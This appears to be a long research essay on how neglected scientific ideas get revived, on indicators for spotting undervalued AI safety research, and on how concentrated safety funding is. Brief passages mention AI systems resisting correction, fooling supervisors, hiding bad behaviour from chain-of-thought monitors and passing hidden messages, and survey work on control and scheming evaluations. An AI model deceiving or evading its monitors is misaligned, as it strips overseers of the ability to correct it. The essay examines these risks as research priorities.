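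Researchers had better reasons to give up on the bacterial theory of ulcers than the popular story suggests. The early bacterial studies blamed the wrong microbes, and other laboratories couldn't repeat their results. One prominent researcher, Edward Rosenow, thought that ulcers came from infections in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected parts, which was dangerous and didn't work. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt found that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and that cutting the nerve that controls acid production could treat them. Many doctors also blamed stress or thought that several causes acted together, so there were more than two theories to choose from.

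Some evidence for the bacteria was available throughout. Researchers had seen bacteria in stomach ulcers under the microscope by 1875. Before Palmer's study, Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the staining method they had used. Palmer cited their paper but went on to use the same method. Other researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs, before and after 1954, but assumed they were there by accident or had arrived after the ulcer.

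Unlike neural networks, the bacterial theory of ulcers had no small group of believers keeping it alive, so funders had hardly any research programme to support, only scattered observations. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* reports that the first new hint of a link came in 1975, that Warren's came in 1979, and that the bacterium was isolated in 1983. Once researchers knew which bacterium to target, they could kill it to see whether the ulcers healed. In 1994 a National Institutes of Health panel accepted that infection was an important cause of ulcers and recommended antibiotics.

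The right theory would have been hard to spot by counting papers. *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models* (2026) used a program to measure how often research abstracts mentioned ulcers together with each proposed cause. Bacterial infection didn't overtake psychological stress until 2001, seven years after the panel's decision. The researchers concluded that such counts aren't enough to judge between theories. A careful reader of Palmer's paper in 1954 could have done better by noticing the warning about his staining method. The warning didn't show that bacteria cause ulcers, but it was a good reason to repeat the study with a different stain, which would have cost very little.

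### How often do neglected papers wake up?

Three famous cases can't show how often neglected work turns out to matter, so some researchers have searched citation records for "sleeping beauties", papers that were rarely cited for years and then drew many citations. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) introduced a score for this, the beauty coefficient, which doesn't require a fixed rule for how long a paper must be neglected.

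They start with the paper's citations in each year, written c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, where c₀ is the year of publication. If citations peak in year m, they draw a straight line from c₀ to the peak. The height of the line in year t is:

ℓₜ = c₀ + t × (cₘ − c₀)/m

The beauty coefficient, B, adds up how far the paper fell below this line each year, divided by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none):

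B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t = 0 to m

Take an invented paper whose citations peak at 20 in its fifth year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Contribution to B | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Its beauty coefficient is 19. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its citations are furthest below the line, here year 4. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10 would score 90, because a longer sleep and a higher peak both raise the score. A paper whose citations climb in a straight line scores zero.

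Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers in the sciences and social sciences. A paper needed a score of about 33 to reach the top 1%, and the top 1,000 papers all scored at least 318. Scores rose smoothly from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, so the team concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

Delayed recognition looks much rarer under stricter definitions. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, found 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) also counted papers with a few early citations, and put the chance of later recognition at about one in a thousand. The studies are largely compatible, since many papers get their recognition somewhat late but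 very few go from complete obscurity to wide use.

Neglected papers that later gain attention often get it from researchers in another field. For about 80% of the top 1,000 such papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships within a small group, and hardly anyone noticed it for about thirty years, until researchers who study networks of all kinds started using his data to test their methods. Papers by famous authors can also be neglected for decades. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein and two colleagues is among the top 15, and its citations began to rise sharply only in 1994.

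Neural networks needed chips from the games industry, and work on mRNA got much help from cancer and stem cell research. Because useful advances can come from outside a field, people inside it may be badly placed to judge which of its neglected ideas will prove useful. But a paper can become popular without being right, and an idea can spread through later papers while people forget the first one.

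### The ideas that stayed wrong

Historians and journalists write about Karikó, but few people write about biochemists who spent decades on a treatment that never worked. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. Suppose scientists neglect 1,000 ideas and ten of them are right. If writers later cover eight of the right ideas and two of the wrong ones, 80% of the neglected ideas that readers hear about will have been vindicated, compared with 1% of all neglected ideas. Nobody can work out the real success rate from famous cases, however many they collect.

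To find that rate, a researcher would have to list ideas while they are still neglected and follow all of them. Van Raan's count does this for papers by including every physics paper in the database that went uncited for five years. But most of those papers probably never contained an important idea, so one in 19,000 is a poor estimate for a serious research agenda. Ke and colleagues left out papers with no citations, which removed about 13 million of the 35 million in their database. That makes sense for a study of how papers gain citations late, but it means their top 1% is not 1% of everything scientists published.

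Funders see more of the failures than historians do. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research for about thirty years, told Olazaran that he had often heard scientists say they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars. He thought most programmes made 80% or 90% of their progress in the first few years. This was one official's impression, and it could be used as an excuse to cut programmes too early. But anyone who wants to fund the next Rosenblatt will also get applications from many people who sound like him but are wrong.

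The ulcer case includes one of these failures. Rosenow also believed that bacteria caused ulcers and also faced growing criticism, but his version of the theory was wrong and led to harmful operations. Expert rejection is therefore weak evidence of whether a researcher is right. Treatment results distinguished the two theories, because killing *Helicobacter pylori* cured people, while removing teeth and tonsils didn't.

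### Is agent foundations another such case?

AI safety was itself marginal until the mid-2010s. Its growth since then shows that more people take the problem seriously, but not that any particular agenda was right.

Agent foundations is the clearest case of a neglected agenda in AI safety. Its supporters argue that other researchers are avoiding the central problem. Nate Soares of MIRI describes this problem as a "sharp left turn", when an AI system quickly becomes capable in many new areas but whatever kept its goals acceptable does not extend to them. He compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people were clever enough, they invented birth control.

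Soares tests other agendas by asking whether they would survive such a jump. Some researchers hope to train AI systems to be truthful. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a highly capable system reliably pursue even a simple physical goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. Other researchers want to train a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares expects its reports to become unreliable when they matter most, because the first system would start to use concepts that the second had never encountered. He supports interpretability research but doubts that it will advance far enough to solve the problem alone. He thinks the solution will require something closer to a real understanding of minds than to a few clever training tricks, which is a reason to do theory first.

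Soares presents the objections as imaginary conversations and admits that he may have misrepresented the people in them. One objection is that he is too confident in the comparison with evolution, because nobody was guiding natural selection to give people the goal of having children, whereas AI developers can watch for bad goals during training and correct them. Another is that capability and good behavior should improve together, because each step of training improves both. Soares answers that many of the gains will come from outside training, much as people get many of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Much of the disagreement depends on that prediction, because if training remains the main source of new abilities, studying today's models is more useful than Soares thinks.

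People have left agent foundations for several reasons. MIRI moved away from technical research in 2024 because its leaders had concluded that it was very unlikely to succeed in time. They could believe this and still think the agenda addresses the right problems. But when an agenda's best-known supporters stop working on it, others may reasonably take this as evidence that it has failed. Theory also gives researchers little feedback, so they can spend years on mathematics without learning whether it will apply to a real system. And few employers will pay for work with no visible results, a pressure Wentworth describes.

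The historical cases offer agent foundations only limited support. Rosenblatt had a machine that could learn simple tasks, Karikó and Weissman had cells that accepted their modified mRNA, and Freedberg and Barron had seen the bacteria. Agent foundations has no comparable case of its theory clearly making a capable AI system safer. Soares could reply that one shouldn't expect any yet, because the problem he describes appears only in systems much more capable than those people can safely test. If so, the lack of results isn't strong evidence against the agenda, but its supporters still have to make their case by argument alone.

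Timing is a bigger difference. Neural network researchers could wait decades for better chips. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the event that would vindicate agent foundations is the one his research is meant to prepare for, so researchers in the field can't count on being vindicated in time for their work to be used.

A few researchers continue the work, including those on the learning-theoretic agenda and on natural abstractions. Soares credits the natural abstractions work with attacking the real problem, though he doubts it will succeed. AI systems that can prove major theorems may now speed up these researchers' mathematics. Papert recalled that he and Minsky sometimes needed years to prove one of their intuitions about perceptrons, and a machine might have saved them much of that time. But faster proofs wouldn't have prevented the mistake that mattered in 1969, which was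 to apply theorems about simple networks to larger ones. Similarly, agent foundations researchers still have to decide which definitions of goals and agency would describe a real AI system before a proof about them is of much use.

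## Which indicators could flag valuable but unfashionable safety work?

A funder or newcomer has to choose an idea while it is still unpopular, so an indicator helps only if they can calculate it before the idea has proved its value. This rules out the beauty coefficient, which identifies a neglected paper only after researchers have started citing it.

A good indicator would measure both how valuable a line of work is and how little attention it gets. Value is much harder to measure than attention, so most candidate indicators either rely on somebody's opinion of value or leave it out. No published test shows that any of them can pick out safety research that later proves important.

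### Expert ratings and headcounts

The most direct approach is to ask experts which topics matter, then check how many people work on them. In *Expert Survey*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas, to rate the importance of the areas they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

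Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76. The table shows some of the ranked areas.

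| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
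| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Evaluations and monitoring did best, and general theory of how neural networks learn did worst. Feature and circuit analysis, the core of mechanistic interpretability, came 60th.

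Dividing these scores by Arb Research's headcounts gives an indicator. Control scored 17.0 and had 5 to 50 full-time researchers. Feature and circuit analysis scored 10.9, and the closest match in Arb Research's list, reverse engineering, had 100 to 200. Even if control had 50 people and reverse engineering only 100, control scored about three times as many points per person. A newcomer with no strong preference who followed this indicator would therefore have chosen control.

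A less expected result is that embedded agency, the part of agent foundations about agents that belong to the world they reason about, scored almost the same as feature and circuit analysis. Yet this reverse engineering work had more people than all the neighbouring theory agendas put together. If the ratings are right, neither area is among the best places for more money, but theory has a stronger claim to it than reverse engineering.

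Points per person is a crude measure, since an area with half the score doesn't necessarily deserve half the people. It may also penalise crowded areas twice, because the tractability question was about extra money and respondents may already have given lower scores to areas that had plenty.

The ratings are shaky. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have come sixth if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5. Respondents probably rated their own subjects, because O'Brien and colleagues invited people who had published on them. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check for favouritism, and it was so small that a few supporters could put an area first.

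The method also fails for the most neglected areas. The 29 areas dropped because too few experts rated them include everything on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research. The survey had no separate area for some other agendas, such as studying how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), a page from the website version of Arb Research's catalogue, estimates that 2 to 20 people work on this.

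Multiplying the two averages gives a low rank to important work that $10 million can't buy. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders with more money or patience. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, another ranking of this kind, likewise found that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. A large funder should therefore look at importance on its own.

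Expert ratings can also reflect fashion. Six of the top ten areas involved evaluating dangerous capabilities, and by January 2026 evaluations were also the largest topic at MATS. The experts may have seen early what the field needed or been influenced by a growing trend. To find out, someone would have to wait a few years and check whether highly rated areas with few people produced more per person than other areas.

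### Signs of a coming surge

Publication counts are cheaper to collect than expert opinions. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used them to look for early signs that a topic is about to take off. They extracted topics from 80,814 papers at five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. A topic shows their warning sign if it meets all four of these conditions:

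- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two most recent intervals.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

Khanbayov and Kurban applied the sign to 2022 and followed the 223 topics with at least ten papers that year. They counted a topic as surging if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022. Thirty topics surged, a base rate of 13.5%. The sign flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them surged, so its precision was 27% (19 of 71) and its recall was 63% (19 of 30).

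At the same rates, 200 topics would divide like this:

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 47 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 126 | 136 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Picking 64 topics at random would catch about nine of the 27 surges, so using the sign roughly doubles the number of hits. But nearly three in four flagged topics never surge, and about 7% of unflagged topics do.

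The test was easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after studying five past surges, including one that emerged only in 2024, in a 3D graphics technique called Gaussian splatting. The conferences also accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could count as surging if its share of papers rose by about a third.

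The larger problem for AI safety is that the sign predicts popularity, not value. Mechanistic interpretability is one of the topics it flags for 2026 to 2028. Papers on it at these conferences rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban think they could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. If they are right, an agenda whose size already worried people will soon get much more crowded.

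The sign also can't detect the revival of an old idea. It missed interpretability as a whole in 2022 because the term was too old to meet the first condition, although the number of papers on it later grew 4.4-fold. Research on individual neurons would fail for the same reason. Very small agendas such as control fail the last two conditions because they rarely produce five papers a year at three of these conferences.

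Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that researchers use the conditions to choose a direction. If many did, they would help cause the surges that the sign predicts, and the sign would look more accurate because its use was making the crowding worse. Authors can also trigger the sign without changing their research, by putting a new phrase in their titles.

A safety funder could instead look for topics that experts rate highly but that lack the sign. Fashion probably won't bring people to these topics in the next few years, so money might make more difference there. No one has tested this approach either, but it makes better use of the numbers than funding the flagged topics.

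Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, offer a simpler measure. They sorted topics from more than 100,000 papers into emerging, booming, mature and declining, using the average age of a topic's papers and its yearly growth over two years:

growth = √(papers this year / papers two years ago) − 1

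By this formula, mechanistic interpretability papers on arXiv grew 129% a year between 2023 and 2025, while all AI safety papers grew 107% a year. Anyone using the formula should therefore subtract the growth of the field and check that the latest year is complete. Xue and colleagues' database has 20,944 papers for 2023 but only 18,145 for 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would seem to shrink by 7% a year.

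### When papers become cheap

Every measure based on paper counts depends on a paper representing a certain amount of human work, and AI is making that assumption unreliable. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

The organisers had tried to limit the number of submissions by allowing each author at most five papers and making all submissions public, with names on them. STOC's call for papers also asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. The committee had seen submissions grow at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. By the committee's figures, ICLR went from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

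The committee attributes the extra submissions to people using AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why they matter. Some of these papers contain real advances. But the number of submissions on a topic no longer shows how many people have thought hard about it, which is what someone needs to know to judge whether the topic is neglected.

AI will also raise paper counts more in some topics than in others. It can produce a paper quickly when a computer can check the result, as with a formal proof or an automated benchmark. It saves less time when researchers have to recruit human subjects, get access to a company's systems or work out what question to ask. A topic might therefore seem to boom or fade because of how much of its research AI can do.

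The warning sign would stop working if accepted papers grew as fast as ICLR submissions, which tripled in a year. A topic that merely kept its share would then pass the 2.5-fold growth condition and also count as surging.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require authors to describe their use of AI in detail. If authors are honest, these descriptions might let analysts distinguish papers that took months from those that took an afternoon. Until journals and conferences require this, counting the people who stay with a topic for several years is safer. These people may account for little of the recent growth, since many safety authors have written only one paper.

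### Novelty and disruption

Other measures estimate a paper's originality from its text or references. One approach is to place papers by subject, as Hao and colleagues did, then calculate how far a new paper is from all earlier ones. Another is to look for unusual combinations of sources. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan looked for papers that cited pairs of journals never before cited together. The most novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited, but they attracted fewer citations at first and appeared in less prestigious journals.

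That is roughly the pattern an indicator of undervalued work should show, though it concerns citations, not usefulness. Novelty is also easy to fake, because a text measure can count new vocabulary as a new idea, and a language model can rewrite an ordinary abstract in unusual terms. Renaming a topic, such as from "reward modelling" to "RLHF", could also make old work look new.

The disruption index, which Chu and Evans used in their study of large fields, divides later papers into those that cite the paper but none of its references (a), those that cite both (b), and those that cite only its references (c):

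disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose eight later papers cite a paper, six of them without citing any of its references, and another 12 cite only its references. Its disruption score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2. If the database is missing the paper's reference list, all eight citing papers are counted as citing the paper alone and the other 12 drop out, so the score rises to 8/8, or 1, the maximum.

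This error is central to a dispute about science as a whole. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied that databases list no references for many older papers, which gives those papers perfect disruption scores, and that the apparent decline comes mostly from recent records having fewer such gaps. Park, Leahey and Funk answered that they still found a clear decline after allowing for those papers, and that their critics' database had more gaps than their own.

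The index is a poor choice for AI safety, whoever is right about the long decline. Citation databases often don't record what forum posts and company reports cite, so the index would either leave out these posts and reports or give them perfect scores. It also needs several years of later citations, by which time a funder could ask people whether the work had been useful.

### Disagreement among reviewers

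A project that half the reviewers love and half dismiss might be a better bet than one they all find fairly good. If the enthusiasts have noticed something the others missed, averaging the scores hides it. The usual measure of this disagreement is the variance of the scores, which increases as the scores spread further from their average.

In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts disagreed most, as measured by variance, about building verifiable and robust AI architectures. Feature and circuit analysis came second, with seven importance ratings that averaged 3.43 but ranged from 1 to 5. That work is part of mechanistic interpretability, one of the most popular agendas in AI safety. Experts can disagree strongly about fashionable work too, so an analyst using disagreement as an indicator would still have to check how many people work on the agenda.

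Raw variance also favours areas with middling scores. If an area averages 5 out of 5, everyone must have given it a 5, so the variance is zero. More generally, if the average on this scale is m, the variance can be at most (5 − m)(m − 1). The variance of the importance ratings was about six times as high for feature and circuit analysis as for the monitoring of AI agents, but most of that difference came from the two areas' averages. After a correction for the small samples, the variance was about two thirds of the maximum possible at that average for feature and circuit analysis, and just over a third for monitoring.

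Some disagreement between raters is due to chance. In 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same 882 submissions, and they disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. With only three or four raters, one rater's bad mood can make an area look controversial.

Funders could learn more from disagreement among reviewers by asking for their reasons, letting them read each other's, and then having them score again. If reviewers still disagree about whether an agenda's central assumption is true, a small grant might pay for an experiment that settles it. More money won't help if they only disagree about how much they like theory. Applicants could exploit a rule that rewards disagreement by asking a friend for a perfect score, so funders would have to choose the reviewers themselves.

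There is no evidence yet that high variance identifies better safety research. It would also have missed some neglected ideas in history, because an idea that almost everyone rejects has low variance too.

### Whether the reason for leaving still holds

Researchers often drop an agenda for a reason that was good at the time. That reason can later stop applying without anyone noticing, because the people who remember it now work on something else. Flagging these agendas would require a register of inactive ones that records why people left, what evidence would show that the reason no longer applies, and when to check again.

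Arb Research already keeps a list of agendas known to be inactive, which it calls the Graveyard. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviewers contacted people from most of the inactive or silent agendas to check for work they had missed. The reviewers could also ask these people why they had stopped.

A register for AI safety might begin with entries like these:

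| Line of work | Why people left or held back | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | Most seemed to respond to unrelated things | Fairer measurements and newer models make them look much clearer |
| Debate between models | Early models argued too badly for useful experiments | Models now argue well |
| Agent foundations | MIRI's leaders thought it very unlikely to succeed in time | AI can prove major theorems, but the time left is still uncertain |

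Debate looks like the best candidate of the three. The survey's ten raters rated its importance 4.1, and Arb Research found only six pieces of work on it in the year to November 2025. The case for neurons is no longer neglected, and faster proofs remove only part of the difficulty with agent foundations.

With a register of the technical obstacles to neural networks and mRNA vaccines, funders could have known when to look at them again. But these examples were picked with hindsight because they succeeded. A fair test would be to take every agenda that researchers had dropped by a certain date, record the reasons they gave at the time, and count how often removing the obstacle led to success.

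People may also say they dropped an approach because it was technically hopeless when they actually ran out of money or wanted a better job. Supporters of a failed agenda can nearly always find some recent change that supposedly rescues it. The best protection is to write down in advance what would justify returning to an agenda, as Ngo asks people to do in arguments about alignment research.

### Assumptions that nobody tests

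An unpopular topic can matter because popular ones depend on it. If 500 people's work relies on an assumption nobody is checking, a small project to check it could be worth more than another project that relies on it. An analyst could find such cases by listing each agenda's assumptions and counting how many people depend on each one and how many are testing it.

Arb Research has done part of this by writing down how each agenda is supposed to make AI safer. Its entries for four assumptions, with the earlier headcounts, give a rough picture:

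| Assumption | Work that relies on it | Work that tests it or prepares for its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Models find it hard to deceive people without practice | Iterative alignment, over 500 people | Deception evaluations, 13 outputs, and scheming evaluations, 7 |
| A model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning | Chain-of-thought monitoring, 10–100 people | Evaluations of hidden messages in a model's output, 5 outputs |
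| Future AI will run on similar hardware and mathematics | Much of interpretability, over 380 people | High-actuation spaces, 7 outputs |
| People can match a machine's concepts to their own | Guaranteed-safe AI, 5 outputs | Natural abstractions, 1–10 people, and the learning-theoretic agenda, 3 |

Guaranteed-safe AI aims to prove that a system's outputs meet a formal safety specification. Such a proof is of little use if the concepts in the specification don't match those the system uses. The few people studying how minds and machines form concepts may therefore matter to guaranteed-safe AI, even though most of them don't work on it. High-actuation spaces is an attempt to infer an AI system's goals in a way that would still work on very different hardware, where probes might not.

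None of these four cases has an empty second column, so the indicator points to thin coverage rather than a complete gap. The second row may deserve the most attention because companies could soon rely on reading models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and the method fails if training teaches models to hide that behaviour. Five outputs in a year seem few for an assumption that others want to build on.

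A related indicator is the number of agendas that would help with each of the field's recognised problems. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses a list of 13 problems that the researcher known as davidad drew up in 2023. It counts 29 agendas that might stop AI systems from carrying their training goals wrongly into new situations, and 26 that bear on a superintelligence fooling its supervisors. Only six address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction, and none addresses the worry that any plan good enough to prevent a catastrophe would be too complicated for people to understand.

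These numbers reflect how the list was made as much as the state of the field. The website describes the problems as part of one view of AI safety, and researchers who reject that view have no reason to work on them. Only three agendas address the risk that somebody else will release an unsafe superintelligence first, but that is largely a policy problem, and the catalogue leaves out policy. The counts also depend on guesses about what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded.

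Anyone can game the indicator by claiming that everyone else's research depends on their topic. A useful entry would have to name a test result that would change what people in the larger agenda do. If they would carry on whatever the test showed, they either don't rely on the assumption or are ignoring the evidence.

Building such a map takes expert reading, and AI can't yet do it unsupervised. Arb Research's reviewers used language models to filter and sort thousands of links, found that this left systematic gaps, and went through the results by hand. Errors still got through. A reader whose group's work is in the "neglected approaches" entry complained that all three titles listed there were invented, although the links were correct, and that a critique beside them didn't exist.

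### Comparison with simple methods

Before spending more on a popular method, a funder can check whether anyone has compared it with the simplest alternative that might do the same job. This takes a few hours per method. The funder writes down what the method is supposed to do, identifies that alternative, and looks for a fair comparison in the most cited papers. If there is none, either the method is overrated or the comparison would make an easy and useful paper.

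The main evidence for this indicator comes from SAEs, because the late comparison with linear probes showed that researchers had overrated SAEs and underrated probes. Comparing a method with a plain alternative can therefore reveal undervalued work directly, since the alternative is often what nobody finds exciting. Researchers were slow to shift their effort after the comparison. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* lists several critical results, yet Arb Research still counted 44 outputs on the topic in a year, against 11 on using known concepts inside a model to monitor it.

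Researchers could apply the same check to other agendas. For chain-of-thought monitoring, the simple alternative is a monitor that sees only the model's actions. For debate, it is a judge who hears from one adviser instead of two. Agent foundations has no obvious equivalent because it doesn't yet offer a method for a practical task, so the indicator doesn't cover the least fashionable work in the field.

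The comparison has to be fair, and researchers can bias it without meaning to. They may spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon on the simple one, or measure the simple one badly, as happened with neurons. A method meant to discover unknown problems may also lose every comparison on known ones. It would help if someone who prefers the simple method ran that part of the experiment.

### Ranking the indicators

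The table ranks the indicators first by how much evidence suggests they can find valuable neglected safety work, then by how easy they are to use. The order is a judgement. The surge sign has had the most formal test, but it ranks fourth because that test was about popularity.

| Rank | Indicator | Evidence | Ease of use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Popular method lacks a comparison with a simple one | Fairly good in one case, SAEs | Easy where there is a clear task | Tried on SAEs, no systematic test |
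| 2 | High expert rating, few people | One small survey and rough headcounts | Easy once the ratings exist | Proposal without a test |
| 3 | Reason for leaving no longer holds | Historical cases chosen with hindsight | Fairly easy, needs honest records | Proposal without a test |
| 4 | Surge sign, used in reverse | 27% precision and 63% recall for popularity, none for value | Easy, but AI-written papers will distort it | Tested only as a forecast of popularity |
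| 5 | Others rely on an assumption that few people test | Plausible examples, no track record | Hard, needs expert reading | Proposal without a test |
| 6 | Novelty or disruption score | Large studies of citations, with disputed data | Hard for forum posts and new work | Tested on other sciences, not on safety |
| 7 | Reviewers disagree strongly | None for safety research | Moderate, needs several reviewers and their reasons | Proposal without a test |

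## How concentrated is the money, and would spreading it protect neglected work?

Finding neglected research helps only if somebody with money acts on it, and in AI safety that funder has mostly been one organisation. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It supplied about 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. That share is falling as other donors arrive, but more donors will protect unpopular research only if they disagree about what is worth funding.

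### Who pays for research outside companies

The most complete recent totals come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a platform for small grants compiles:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
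| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

Many of these figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. By these figures, Coefficient's share is 72% for 2025 and 54% for 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which was 1.8 in 2025 and should be about 3.0 in 2026.

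Even that may overstate the change. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026, and its programme also covers biological threats and young people's use of AI. Some funders also share donors. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

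Coefficient's funding commitments are meanwhile growing very fast. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

The field has had a second large donor before. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, gave at least $18.7 million to named AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return money. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024), Open Philanthropy wrote that the collapse left "a sizable funding gap". Open Philanthropy's own assets had also fallen by half before recovering half of the loss. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had dropped together, so having two donors protected the field less than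 it seemed to.

The next wave of donors could have the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their staff and investors rich. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says this could add about $40 billion a year to philanthropy as a whole if donors spend a tenth of their new wealth annually. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. There would be many new donors, but their fortunes would all depend on AI companies, and many would have learned about safety from the same colleagues.

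Governments began paying for safety research on a large scale in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accounts for about $159 million and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, for $74 million. With programmes in Canada, Australia, the US and the EU, the total comes to about $339 million. That is less than Coefficient, a philanthropic funder, committed in 2025 alone, even though most of the government budgets cover several years. Berger adds that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

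Venture capitalists had put about $268 million into five AI safety and security start-ups by the end of 2025. They expect a return, so they favour work that customers will buy. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and then another $150 million (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). A company working on agent foundations would have nothing comparable to sell.

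Most published safety research has no visible connection to safety funders. Two large machine learning conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only about 150 had authors from a known safety organisation or named a safety funder in their acknowledgements. This count is a minimum because some acknowledgements are easy to miss. Universities and companies presumably paid for most of the rest, so safety funders have only limited power to steer this research.

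### Is interpretability short of money?

Comparing paper counts with grant totals suggests that interpretability gets about 37 times as much attention from researchers as its funding would predict. The calculation is:

gap = (the agenda's papers ÷ its grants) ÷ (all papers ÷ all grants)

A gap of 1 means an agenda has the average number of papers per dollar. The figure of 37 depends on a list that assigns only $1.04 million in grants to interpretability, which is far too low.

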